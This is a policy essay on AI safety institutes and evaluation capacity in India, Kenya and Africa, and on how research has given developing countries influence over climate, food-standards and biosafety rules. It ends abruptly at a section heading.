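Britain set up the first AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 inside its science and technology ministry. The United States put its own, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*. Both began without a founding statute and relied on voluntary agreements with companies for access to models.

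Britain initially committed £100 million to its AI safety institute, which had hired more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The institute published Inspect, free software for evaluating AI models, which a team in Nairobi or São Paulo can use without permission.

A central institute can pay well, build up experience and answer a minister's questions quickly. However, a new government can easily redirect an institute that was not established by statute. A central institute also concentrates scarce specialists in one place. India or Brazil could probably staff one without seriously depleting its universities, but Kenya might have to hire people who would otherwise supervise its doctoral students.

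### India's hub and its university partners

India chose to spread the work out. In August 2024, a Carnegie Endowment essay (2024) argued for a national institute and predicted that companies would support one, because a country able to test AI may have less need for burdensome regulation. The government then consulted companies, academics and civil society on how the institute should operate, according to a reply to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The plan appeared in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025).

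The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission. Each partner sets up its own "cell", and the hub assigns work based on the partners' expertise. In May 2025, IndiaAI opened a call for partners to universities, research bodies, companies and start-ups. The institute's mandate includes developing Indian benchmarks and tools, writing guidelines, training people and preparing India for more advanced systems.

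This design suits a country whose safety researchers are spread over many organisations. A professor in Madras can contribute without giving up a permanent post, and the institute doesn't need to outbid other employers for every engineer. But the hub still needs enough experts of its own to notice when a cell has done poor work. It also needs strict rules on conflicts of interest, since a company could run a cell while selling the kind of system that another cell tests.

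It is unclear to what extent the institute exists. IndiaAI wrote in its call for partners that the institute "has been established". In July 2026, more than a year later, the junior technology minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that it "is being established", ANI reported. An opinion piece in October was titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026). A few days later Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, pointed to the lack of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Developing benchmarks is part of the first task in the institute's mandate.

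India does fund research under the same part of the mission. More than 400 teams applied in the second round, and a committee chose five projects on subjects including deepfake detection, bias audits and security testing (AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*). For now, the institute looks more like a funding programme than like its British counterpart.

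The money has also come slowly. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion and planned 10 billion for 2026–27. Together with the 192 million spent in 2024–25, these three years account for about 18% of the five-year total. If safety spending has kept the same pace, it totals about 36 million rupees, or $440,000, which is less than one year's budget for the ten-person centre in Nairobi costed earlier.

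Officials could already use the institute's help. On 8 October 2026, India's technology minister promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not appeared by early December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). An institute with its own technical staff could tell the ministry which of those developments affect the policy.

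### A regional institute for Africa

The European Union's AI Office is the main working example of a regional body. It is part of the European Commission and has had more than 125 staff. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The African Union (AU) can adopt a strategy for its 55 member states, but it has no comparable power over companies and depends on governments to pass and enforce rules.

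The most detailed case for an African institute is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 white paper with 25 authors. Seven of them work at the Global Center on AI Governance, which helped launch the Cape Town hub, and four work at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. Most of the rest work at other African organisations, such as South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. Four list affiliations with universities in Britain or Luxembourg, and one works for the Canadian agency that funds the Cape Town hub.

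Only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. This figure, the paper's best known, comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center produces. A country counted as active if there was evidence of government frameworks, government actions or work by outside organisations.

A country could therefore count as active because of a single charity, even if its government had done nothing. The standard for a framework was also low. The evidence for Kenya includes a passage in its digital masterplan that calls for a future national plan to make AI safe. On the other hand, the index collected its data between November 2021 and November 2023, so it missed the AI policy framework that South Africa published for comment in 2024. The 26.8% is a fair guide to how little was happening in 2023, but not to the situation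 now.

The paper makes five proposals:

- Governments should base AI safety policy on human rights, with legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected.
- Africa should have its own AI safety institute.
- Schools, universities and civil-society groups should teach the public about AI and its risks.
- Researchers should build an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
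- The AU should hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish an annual report and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of African users.

The proposed African institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and advise governments. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Sharing this work across countries makes sense because languages such as Swahili and Hausa cross borders, and few African countries could staff a full laboratory. But the proposal has no budget, host country or legal form, and 55 governments will find it hard to agree on all three. A regional institute might also be slow to answer a ministry's urgent question about a contract. Each country would still need somebody to pass on its questions and explain the answers.

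The early-warning system would monitor social media, messaging and radio in languages that few people now monitor. Governments that already use AI to watch their opponents, as Uganda's and Zimbabwe's reportedly do, could use such a system for the same purpose, a risk the paper doesn't resolve. It would be safer for independent researchers to run the system and publish what they flag.

The closest thing to a follow-up is the Cape Town hub, which opened in September 2025. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town co-wrote the paper. The AU had appointed an advisory group on AI, peace and security before the paper came out, but it does not appear to have founded an institute since.

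### Kenya and the international network

At a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, governments announced plans for a network of AI safety institutes. Ten countries and the European Union took part, according to Tech Policy Press, but Kenya did not. Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become separate members. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* lists the ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

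In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Sources still use the old name and disagree about which members belong to the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members and place Kenya and Singapore in the Global South, while Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, places only Kenya there. Of the network's ten members, the World Bank classifies only Kenya as middle-income. China is not a member, but several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

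It is unclear whether Kenya has a dedicated AI safety institute. Accounts of the joint tests treat Kenya's team as one of the national institutes, yet *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated institute or office. Thigo has represented Kenya in the network. "Kenya's institute" may therefore be a team that the government assembles when needed, with no founding law or permanent staff.

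| Body | Legal status | Staff | Money | Main work so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | £100 million at the start | Model tests, free evaluation software |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Part of a five-year government mission | Unclear | A share of 204.6 million rupees over five years | Call for partners; related research grants |
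| European AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | More than 125 | European Union budget | Oversight of general-purpose models |
| Kenya's institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Swahili tests in two joint exercises |
| African AI safety institute | Proposal | None | None | None |

Membership has given Kenya experience in testing and a place in technical discussions that larger middle-income countries don't have, but access is still a problem. Thigo said in February 2026 that many of his colleagues still evaluate models from the outside, and that researchers in poorer countries lack computing power and red-teaming skills. If the team has no permanent staff, Kenya could also lose much of what it has learned when a few people change jobs.

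### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Most developing countries won't have an institute soon, so some research organisations have formed their own network. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched on 20 February 2026 at the AI summit in New Delhi. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Unlike the official network, it consists mainly of universities and civil-society organisations, but India's safety institute was due to sit on its steering committee.

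According to Digital Watch, the network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages, which could help officials check the promises on multilingual testing that AI companies made at the summit
- a classification of harms related to gender, to support a database of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, which ITS Rio would help apply to AI's effects on jobs
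- tests of whether language models meet the needs of doctors and other clinicians

The procurement guidelines may matter most, because they could give officials a reason to use the other four. A Telugu benchmark, for example, will affect few patients if hospitals are not required to check its scores before buying. The network had no results at its launch, and February 2027 would be a reasonable time to check for them.

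Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras and sits on the network's scientific council, warned at the launch that there were already too many such initiatives. He mentioned an African capacity-building network, a Chinese one that few people in the room had heard of, and a United Nations network of training institutes to which he also belongs. These networks will often approach the same funders, and Ravindran asked how many of them the Gates Foundation would want to fund. He wanted them to coordinate, and he wanted the new network to be one node in the international network of institutes.

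He also suggested that they choose problems that researchers can solve only by working across borders. Tracing how one update to a foreign model affects health services in India, Kenya and Brazil would qualify, since researchers in any one country would see only part of the pattern. Running the same hospital study in India and Brazil just because a grant requires two countries would not. Swahili benchmarks would also benefit from teams in several places. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub pointed out that people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently, and Swahili is spoken well beyond Kenya.

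Thigo called the network "timely but also late" and asked it to publish its own AI safety report, with a broad definition of safety. A report could make the network better known but would also take staff away from the five projects.

### Testing frontier models or systems already in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the official institutes test the wrong things for poorer countries, because the institutes look for dangerous abilities in frontier models and have no mandate to check systems that already decide who gets welfare or medical attention. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

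In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a government in South America's Southern Cone used to score 3.9 million children for risk. The region includes both middle-income and high-income countries. The audit found that the model actually predicted whether the authorities would place a child in a programme that separated them from their family. The developers had picked this target because it was the easiest to predict, although many children suffer serious harm without ever being separated.

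The model's headline score was 0.94. This means that if someone picks one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model gives the first child the higher risk 94% of the time. It does not mean that 94% of the alerts are right. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and at the threshold in use the model caught 73% of them. If the government flags the riskiest 5%, the share of flagged children who are later separated is

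0.003 × 0.73 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 4.4%

So about one alert in 23 correctly predicts a separation. Some of the other flagged children may still need help, but a caseworker who has heard only the 0.94 figure will probably trust the alerts far too much. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the developers had left out of its training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

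Eticas was able to publish its audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. The audit, funded by the Inter-American Development Bank, used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were correct for 68% of the men it flagged and 39% of the women. It also missed women in that age group more often than it should have. Neither audit required the resources needed to test a frontier model.

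Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the main shortages are funding and demand, and that expertise will follow once funders require independent evaluation. This is plausible for audits like these, which small teams carried out on modest budgets, but less convincing for a country where nobody can yet supervise such a team. Eticas also sells audits through its commercial arm, so it would benefit from the requirement it recommends.

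Their criticism is largely right about what the institutes do in practice, but some of it goes too far. They give the institutes' average budget as $10 million without citing a source, and the average hides how much more Britain spends. They treat the *International AI Safety Report* as the network's own work, although a separate group of experts wrote it. India's institute has an explicit mandate to make AI safe when organisations deploy it, but it has hardly begun. The network's joint exercises have also tested fraud and everyday requests in languages such as Swahili and Telugu, although these were laboratory tests.

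One argument for frontier testing is that governments now build services on general-purpose models from abroad, including many new chatbots for farmers, patients and citizens. When a developer changes its model, dozens of services can change at once, and one test of the model may alert all their operators to a problem. Eticas found, for example, that a farming service in Kenya and India had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. An institute that tested how easily the underlying model follows such instructions would help every service built on it.

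Criminals abroad can also use frontier models against countries whose governments never bought those models, and no audit of Kenya's own systems would reveal that danger.

Kenya can get many of the results of British and American tests in English through the network, so repeating those tests would make little sense. It can add its own tests in Swahili, especially of the scams that Kenyans face. Most of its evaluators would do more good checking systems that Kenyan hospitals and welfare offices already use, because foreign institutes are unlikely to check those.

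## How research gives a state influence, judged by climate, food and biosafety rules

A test may be enough to persuade a country's own health ministry but have no effect on international rules. To influence those rules, the country has to win acceptance for its findings in negotiations with governments that have their own findings and interests. Governments have negotiated over climate change, food safety and genetically modified organisms for decades, so these fields offer better evidence than AI on how often research influences international rules.

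### From naming a problem to applying a rule

The path from research to a working rule has five steps, and each needs different people.

| Step | Expertise it needs | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a problem | A few people who can challenge how others have described or measured it | An alliance that keeps repeating the demand |
| Assessing the evidence | Many published specialists with access to journals | Scientists abroad, in part |
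| Briefing negotiators | People who can explain a technical point within hours | Borrowed experts, often from charities |
| Drafting the text | Lawyers and diplomats who know the procedure | Votes, a united bloc, or a market that exporters need |
| Adapting the result at home | Scientists, lawyers and inspectors who know local conditions | Model laws and consultants, usually with worse results |

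Research that identifies a problem can cost little. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American think tank, ranked India and China among the largest contributors to global warming. Oceans and forests absorb part of the world's emissions, and the institute credited each country with a share of this absorption in proportion to its emissions. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi objected that this rewarded the biggest polluters, and in 1991 they divided the absorption among countries by population instead.

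Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world emits 100 units and nature absorbs 50. A country with 6% of the emissions and 16% of the people gets credit for 3 units under the American method, which leaves it with net emissions of 3. Under the Indian method it gets credit for 8, more than it emits, so it has no net emissions. The preamble to the 1992 climate convention notes that emissions per person in developing countries are still relatively low. The two researchers gave India's diplomats a calculation to support their case, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to that wording, because India's government had its own reasons to want it.

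Small island states relied on foreign experts in the climate talks. The Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a legal charity in London, advised them in the early 1990s. Climate Analytics, a research institute in Berlin, later helped them argue for limiting warming to 1.5°C, a figure that appears in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Outside experts can brief negotiators well because the work is intense and short. They are much less suited to the last step, applying the rule, because that work continues every week for years after they leave.

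### Three theories of influence

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert influence, Haas (1992) argues that governments listen to experts mainly when they don't understand a problem well enough to know what they want. Haas uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Economists or engineers can form such a community, as natural scientists can, but a whole profession doesn't count because its members disagree about goals.

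Experts usually start to gain influence when there is a crisis or a surprising discovery. Leaders ask them what is happening, and the answer can change how leaders see their country's interests. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence can outlast the crisis. Haas expects a community of experts that spans several countries to have much more lasting influence than a national one.

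Haas also says the theory has limits, because the international distribution of power restricts what experts can achieve and leaders sometimes consult them only to justify a decision already made. Expert agreement can also end a negotiation. Haas notes that in talks on commodity trade, the experts concluded that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

On this theory, a country with few researchers will mostly receive ideas from elsewhere. It could still have influence if one or two of its experts belong to the international network and also advise their own government. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most later research looked only at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases, many chosen because experts mattered, can't show how often experts fail to have influence.

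Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, start from campaigners instead. They describe a norm's life cycle in three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about proper conduct, persuade some states to adopt the norm. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow quickly to gain legitimacy or avoid embarrassment, even without pressure from their own citizens. Eventually, states take the norm for granted.

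Norms rarely begin to spread by imitation rather than persuasion until about a third of states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach 20 states, roughly a third of those that existed in 1930, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. In May 1997, 60 states supported a ban on land mines, and by the end of the year more than 120 had signed the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why the tipping point lies where it does. They add that some states' support matters more, either because the norm can't work without them or because they have moral standing, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela in the land mine campaign.

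Under this theory, a country with few researchers has better prospects. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 65 states, and the African Group has 54. But Finnemore and Sikkink also expect states to copy countries they regard as successful, which has tended to favour Western norms. A poor country's proposal may therefore need a lot of support before other states begin to copy it.

In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya (2004) argues that local actors often adapt a norm from outside rather than accept or reject it whole. They remove parts of it, connect it to existing practices and use it to strengthen institutions they already value, which Acharya calls "localization". In the 1990s the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) took up a European idea about security cooperation, which its members could fit to their habit of informal consultation. It largely rejected a proposal to let members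 involve themselves in each other's internal affairs, because this clashed with its rule against interference.

The people who do this work must be trusted locally and must not look like agents of a foreign power. In ASEAN's case, they included a network of policy institutes from countries such as Indonesia and Malaysia. A country with few researchers would therefore do best to assign them to the last step. However, Acharya notes that localization need not change the views of whoever promoted the norm abroad. A state can therefore gain considerable control over how a rule works at home without affecting the global version.

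### Attendance, authorship and changed text

Studies of influence usually count whatever is easiest to count, such as attendance and authorship. Attendance matters because an absent country can't object, but a delegate may sit through a week of meetings without speaking. Authorship shows who helped write an expert assessment, but a few members may dominate a large team, and the assessment may not affect the rule.

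Changes to the draft text of a rule are a better measure of influence. A researcher compares successive drafts, finds out who asked for each change and checks whether it stayed in the final version. Even then, a country may get its wording only because a stronger state wanted the same thing. Haas therefore recommends asking which other outcomes were realistic, and comparing governments that the experts advised with governments they didn't, before and after the advice. Comparing drafts also can't detect influence that leaves no trace in them, such as when nobody makes a proposal because everyone knows India would block it.

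### Who writes the climate panel's reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Governments nominate most of its authors, and the panel's elected bureau makes the final choice. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) reports that 11% of the first report's authors, in 1990, worked at institutions in the "global south", compared with 38% for the sixth report, completed in 2023. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) puts the share at 42%, or 280 people, for the report now in preparation. *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations* (Eco-Business) cites a separate count of 31% for the fifth report and 35% for the sixth.

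The increase is real, but it is for a broad category that includes all of Asia except Japan, even rich countries such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia. The category also combines middle-income countries whose shares of authors differ widely. South America has about 12% of the seventh report's authors and 5% of the world's people, while Africa has about 11% of the authors and 19% of the people. China has 29 authors, or 4%, and 17% of the world's people. The University of Cape Town has ten authors, more than any other university except Imperial College London.

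Half of the seventh report's authors are citizens of global south countries. The gap between this share and the 42% reflects people who work elsewhere. For example, nine of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship are registered with institutions outside India, where Indian negotiators can't easily call on them.

Many IPCC authors who work in developing countries trained abroad. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) traced the careers of those who wrote the fifth report's volume on cutting emissions. They found that American and British institutions dominated the authors' training, and that a small number of authors regularly wrote together. In *Who writes international climate change reports?*, Corbera adds that the group looks more varied by official country than by education.

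This roughly fits Haas's theory, since shared training helps create shared standards of evidence. It suggests that a doctorate abroad has been a common way into the network, and that a country training all its researchers at home may have to work harder to get them known. It doesn't show that a Kenyan with a British doctorate will argue like a British scientist. Finnemore and Sikkink's work suggests a drawback to training abroad, because they see professional training as teaching people what to value as well as how to do the work.

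The research that IPCC authors assess is less diverse than the authors themselves. The panel still relies mainly on research from Europe, North America and Oceania, according to PreventionWeb's *ANALYSIS-Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations*. Yamina Saheb, a French and Algerian citizen who helped write the sixth report, told Tandon, of the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the literature it cites is almost entirely in English and that journal subscriptions are the greatest obstacle for experts in poorer countries. In an earlier Carbon Brief analysis of 100 of the most cited climate papers from 2016 to 2020, fewer than 1% of authors worked in Africa. An African author on the panel therefore spends much of their time assessing research from other regions.

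The IPCC doesn't pay its authors, although it helps those from developing countries with travel. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian who worked on three IPCC reports, used to joke with colleagues that climate change was his hobby because he got no Brazilian funding for it. In a survey of contributors, 31% named insufficient financial support from their home country as a barrier, and only 65% agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully.

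A country can also scrutinise an assessment without writing it. Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, working in India, examined 556 of the sixth report's scenarios for limiting warming. They found that in these scenarios, incomes per person in 2050 were far lower in regions such as South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries. The scenarios were in a public database, so the study needed skilled analysts but no modelling centre. The study gave Indian negotiators a specific objection to the scenarios' assumptions.

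### How governments change the wording

IPCC authors write the reports, but governments set the questions, comment on drafts and approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Approval is by consensus, so even a delegation backed by few scientists can delay a sentence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) contrasts the IPCC with the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which has no comparable assembly of governments.

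Governments used that power in Berlin in April 2014. The draft summary included figures that grouped countries by World Bank income band and showed how fast emissions had grown in upper-middle-income countries, especially in China. Several developing countries objected, fearing that the grouping would weaken the distinction in climate talks between developed countries and everyone else. Governments removed the figures from the summary, but they stayed in the full report. The objectors supplied no new evidence, though they needed someone who understood what the figures implied.

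The dispute over the seventh report's timetable shows the same power. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* reports that China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya resisted a faster schedule, partly because it would make participation harder for developing countries. Kenya has the same right as Germany to withhold consent, even though it has far fewer climate scientists.

However, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and a government can bias a report. They examine governments' comments on the draft summary of the sixth report's volume on cutting emissions, which comes much closer to measuring influence than counting authors does. If they are right, a country gains something from having authors on the panel, even though those authors are supposed to work independently of their country.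 Some of the apparent influence of research would also come from nationality.

According to a more favourable account in Climate Home News, each round of IPCC reports has included more research from developing regions, and the sixth gave prominence to equity and development. That is plausible, but the emphasis on equity may not have come from that research, since rich-country authors also write about equity and developing-country governments demanded it.

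Brazil's proposal of May 1997 is probably the clearest case of researchers in a middle-income country shaping a climate treaty. Luiz Gylvan Meira Filho, a physicist who headed the Brazilian Space Agency, was one of the main people behind it. The proposal based each rich country's emissions target on how much its past emissions had warmed the planet, and required countries that missed their targets to pay into a fund for clean projects in developing countries. At Kyoto that December, negotiators turned the fund into the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries earn credits by paying for such projects. They dropped the penalties and sent the formula on past emissions for further study.

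Brazil's experts were working inside government, as Haas's theory would predict, and the treaty contains a recognisable version of their idea. However, only the part that the United States could turn into a market survived. Brazil's research helped get the proposal considered, but it wasn't enough to get richer states to accept the penalties.

### Paying for seats at the food standards body

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, writes international food standards. The standards are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules in force since 1995, a country that follows them is in a strong position if another state challenges its food rules. A country with stricter rules generally needs a scientific justification. Exporters such as Kenya and Brazil therefore have good reason to take part in writing the standards.

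The first Codex Trust Fund, which ran from about 2004 to 2015, paid for more than 2,000 people from developing countries and countries in economic transition to attend Codex meetings. It also aimed to help governments prepare better and improve their scientific contributions. An independent review in 2010 found that the fund had succeeded in widening attendance but had made less progress on its other two aims. The final evaluation also found that it had brought more countries to the meetings, but some governments struggled to keep up their attendance when the support ended.

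A new fund replaced it in 2016 and gives countries grants over several years to strengthen their own arrangements for Codex work. This change is sensible because a delegate with an agreed national position and data from local farms can do much more than one who only read the papers on the way to the meeting. But knowing that a country sent a delegate or set up a national committee doesn't tell us whether a standard changed.

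The first fund did pay for some research. In one project, scientists collected sorghum samples in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan and tested them for mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce. International experts had little African data on the grain, which hundreds of millions of Africans and Indians eat. Without local samples, which votes can't replace, a safety limit may be too loose for people who eat sorghum every day or impossible for their farmers to meet.

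Middle-income countries have also led the drafting. Ecuador chaired the working group on limits for cadmium, a toxic metal, in chocolate, with Brazil and Ghana as co-chairs. Cocoa from parts of Latin America contains a lot of cadmium because of the soil, so a strict limit could keep many small farmers out of the market. In 2018 Codex set a limit that producers could accept, 0.9 milligrams per kilogram for chocolate with at least 70% cocoa. But to sell in the European Union, one of their largest markets, they have to meet its stricter limit of 0.8 for the same chocolate.

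China had almost the opposite experience with ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. Chinese consumers eat more pig organs than Americans do, and organs can contain more residue than muscle. China submitted its own studies, but after examining them in 2010 the international expert committee kept the limits it had already recommended. Codex adopted those limits in 2012 by 69 votes to 67. China kept its ban, and by 2020 the largest American pork companies had stopped using the drug, largely so that they could sell to China.

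### The African Group and the biosafety protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety governs trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. States negotiated it from 1996 to 2000. At the time, most African countries had few molecular biologists and no law on such organisms. South Africa was an exception, as it had its own research base and grew modified crops commercially. The leading African negotiator, Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, was an ecologist who headed the environment agency of Ethiopia, then a low-income country.

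The African Group submitted a complete draft protocol early in the talks, so others had to respond to its articles. It got outside scientific and legal help, notably from the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation based in Malaysia. It also became the core of a much larger bloc that included most developing countries. The opposing Miami Group consisted of the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which exported genetically modified crops or expected to.

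| What the African Group wanted | What the protocol provides |
|---|---|
| Importers' consent before any modified organism arrives | Consent before the first shipment of organisms for release, such as seeds; a lighter procedure for grain meant for food, feed or processing |
| A right to refuse imports when the science is uncertain | Included |
| A right to consider social and economic effects | Included, if consistent with a country's other international obligations |
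| Strict rules on who pays for damage | Postponed; a more modest supplementary agreement followed in 2010 |
| Coverage of products made from modified organisms | Mostly left out |

Judged by changes to the text, this is an impressive record for a group with so few scientists. But the European Union also wanted a right to refuse imports under uncertainty, because many of its consumers distrusted modified food, and the protocol might have included that right without the African Group. The articles on social effects and liability are better evidence of African influence, since developing countries pressed for them and most rich countries were reluctant, but they also ended up as the weakest provisions.

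Finnemore and Sikkink's theory fits the case better than Haas's. The African Group's advisers shared strong values, but biologists disagreed about how dangerous the crops were, so no united expert community supported the draft. The group's influence came mostly from its numbers, its moral claims and its early text. More than 170 states have since joined the protocol. The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina have not, although their exporters are still subject to the rules of countries that have.

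The shortage of scientists mattered more afterwards. An importing country has to base its decision on a risk assessment. It can require the exporter to carry out and pay for the assessment, but it still needs people who can find mistakes in it. The African Union produced a model law, and a UN programme helped more than 100 countries draft national rules, but neither could supply a botanist who knew which local plants might cross with a modified crop.

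Having such experts isn't always enough either. Kenya passed a biosafety law in 2009 and set up an authority to apply it. In November 2012 the cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food, soon after a French study reported tumours in rats that had eaten modified maize. The journal retracted the study a year later because the results were inconclusive, but the cabinet kept the ban until October 2022. The African Group had won Kenya the right to make this decision itself, but for ten years the ban rested partly on a foreign study that Kenyan scientists were able to criticise.

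### Whether research causes the influence

Countries that do more research often have more say over global rules, but the research may not be the reason. Large and rich states can afford universities, and they also have big markets, many diplomats and aid budgets. A comparison of all countries can therefore show a link between research and influence even if research has no effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of large countries and a tenth of small ones get their wording into a treaty, whether or not they have strong research.

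| | With strong research | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Large countries | 8, of which 4 change the text | 2, of which 1 changes it |
| Small countries | 10, of which 1 changes the text | 30, of which 3 change it |
| All countries | 5 of 18, or 28% | 4 of 32, or 12.5% |

In the bottom row, countries with strong research seem more than twice as successful, but within each size group, research makes no difference. China and India have plenty of both research and power, so their successes are weak evidence of what Kenya could gain from an institute.

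Power can also create research capacity. One of the two chairs of each IPCC working group must come from a developing country, a rule that exists more because there are many such countries than because of what they publish. States also pay for research where they have the most at stake. Saudi Arabia has 13 authors on the IPCC's seventh report. Only five of them are Saudi citizens, and five work at a petroleum research centre named after a Saudi king. A country with a strong interest in the outcome would send skilled diplomats even if it had no authors, so anyone who measured influence by counting authors would credit them with what the diplomats achieved.

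These cases help separate the effect of research from that of political weight. The African Group changed the protocol with votes and little research, so a state can have influence without a strong research base. China had research on pig organs but lost the vote, so research isn't enough, even for a very large state. Brazil had both in 1997, but its experts' idea appeared in the treaty within months, while the country's size had hardly changed. Brazil's weight in the talks may explain why others listened, but not why the proposal took that particular form.

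Better evidence would come from comparing countries that resemble each other in everything except research. The current Codex fund chooses among applications, so evaluators could compare countries that just won a grant with countries that just missed one. They could then trace each country's written comments through later drafts and count how many changed a standard. Members of the African Group share the bloc's votes, so a similar comparison among them would show whether those with more scientists got more of their own wording into the common position.

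## What influence developing countries have had on AI rules

International rules on AI are much younger than those on climate or food. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, date from 2019, and most later texts are voluntary. It is easier to find out which developing countries took part in writing these texts than which of them changed the wording.

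### Who takes part

Okolo and Raji surveyed which Global Majority countries had joined the main treaties, declarations and sets of principles by July 2025.

| Text | Who wrote it | Global Majority countries |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | OECD members | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are members; Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere from outside |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, with 194 member states | Many are members |
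| Santiago Declaration, 2023 | Latin American and Caribbean governments | The region's own text |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, with invited states | Five helped to draft it; none had signed |
| Africa Declaration on AI, 2025 | African governments, at a summit in Rwanda | 49 of the African Union's 55 members |

The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay sent people to the negotiations, but none of them was among the treaty's 16 signatories ten months after it opened for signature. Colombia and Costa Rica joined the OECD after it had adopted its AI principles, so only two of the four OECD members in the table had a full say in writing them. Brazil and Egypt accepted the principles after others had finished the text.

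Developing countries have had more control over regional texts. Governments in Southeast Asia adopted seven principles close to the OECD's, then added case studies and risk-assessment templates for companies in the region. The African Union consulted dozens of experts from across the continent on its 2024 strategy. The strategy shares some language with the European Union's AI Act but sorts risks differently, into four groups. One covers environmental damage, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, and another covers threats to African values and knowledge. Acharya calls this kind of adaptation localization. The African strategy is not binding, and the European law did not change.

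Developing countries have also begun to host AI summits. Britain, South Korea and France hosted the early ones, in which Okolo and Raji saw a "glaring absence of Global Majority leadership". Rwanda, a low-income country, then hosted an African summit with more than 2,000 delegates in April 2025, and India hosted the global summit in February 2026.

### Votes that need technical reasons

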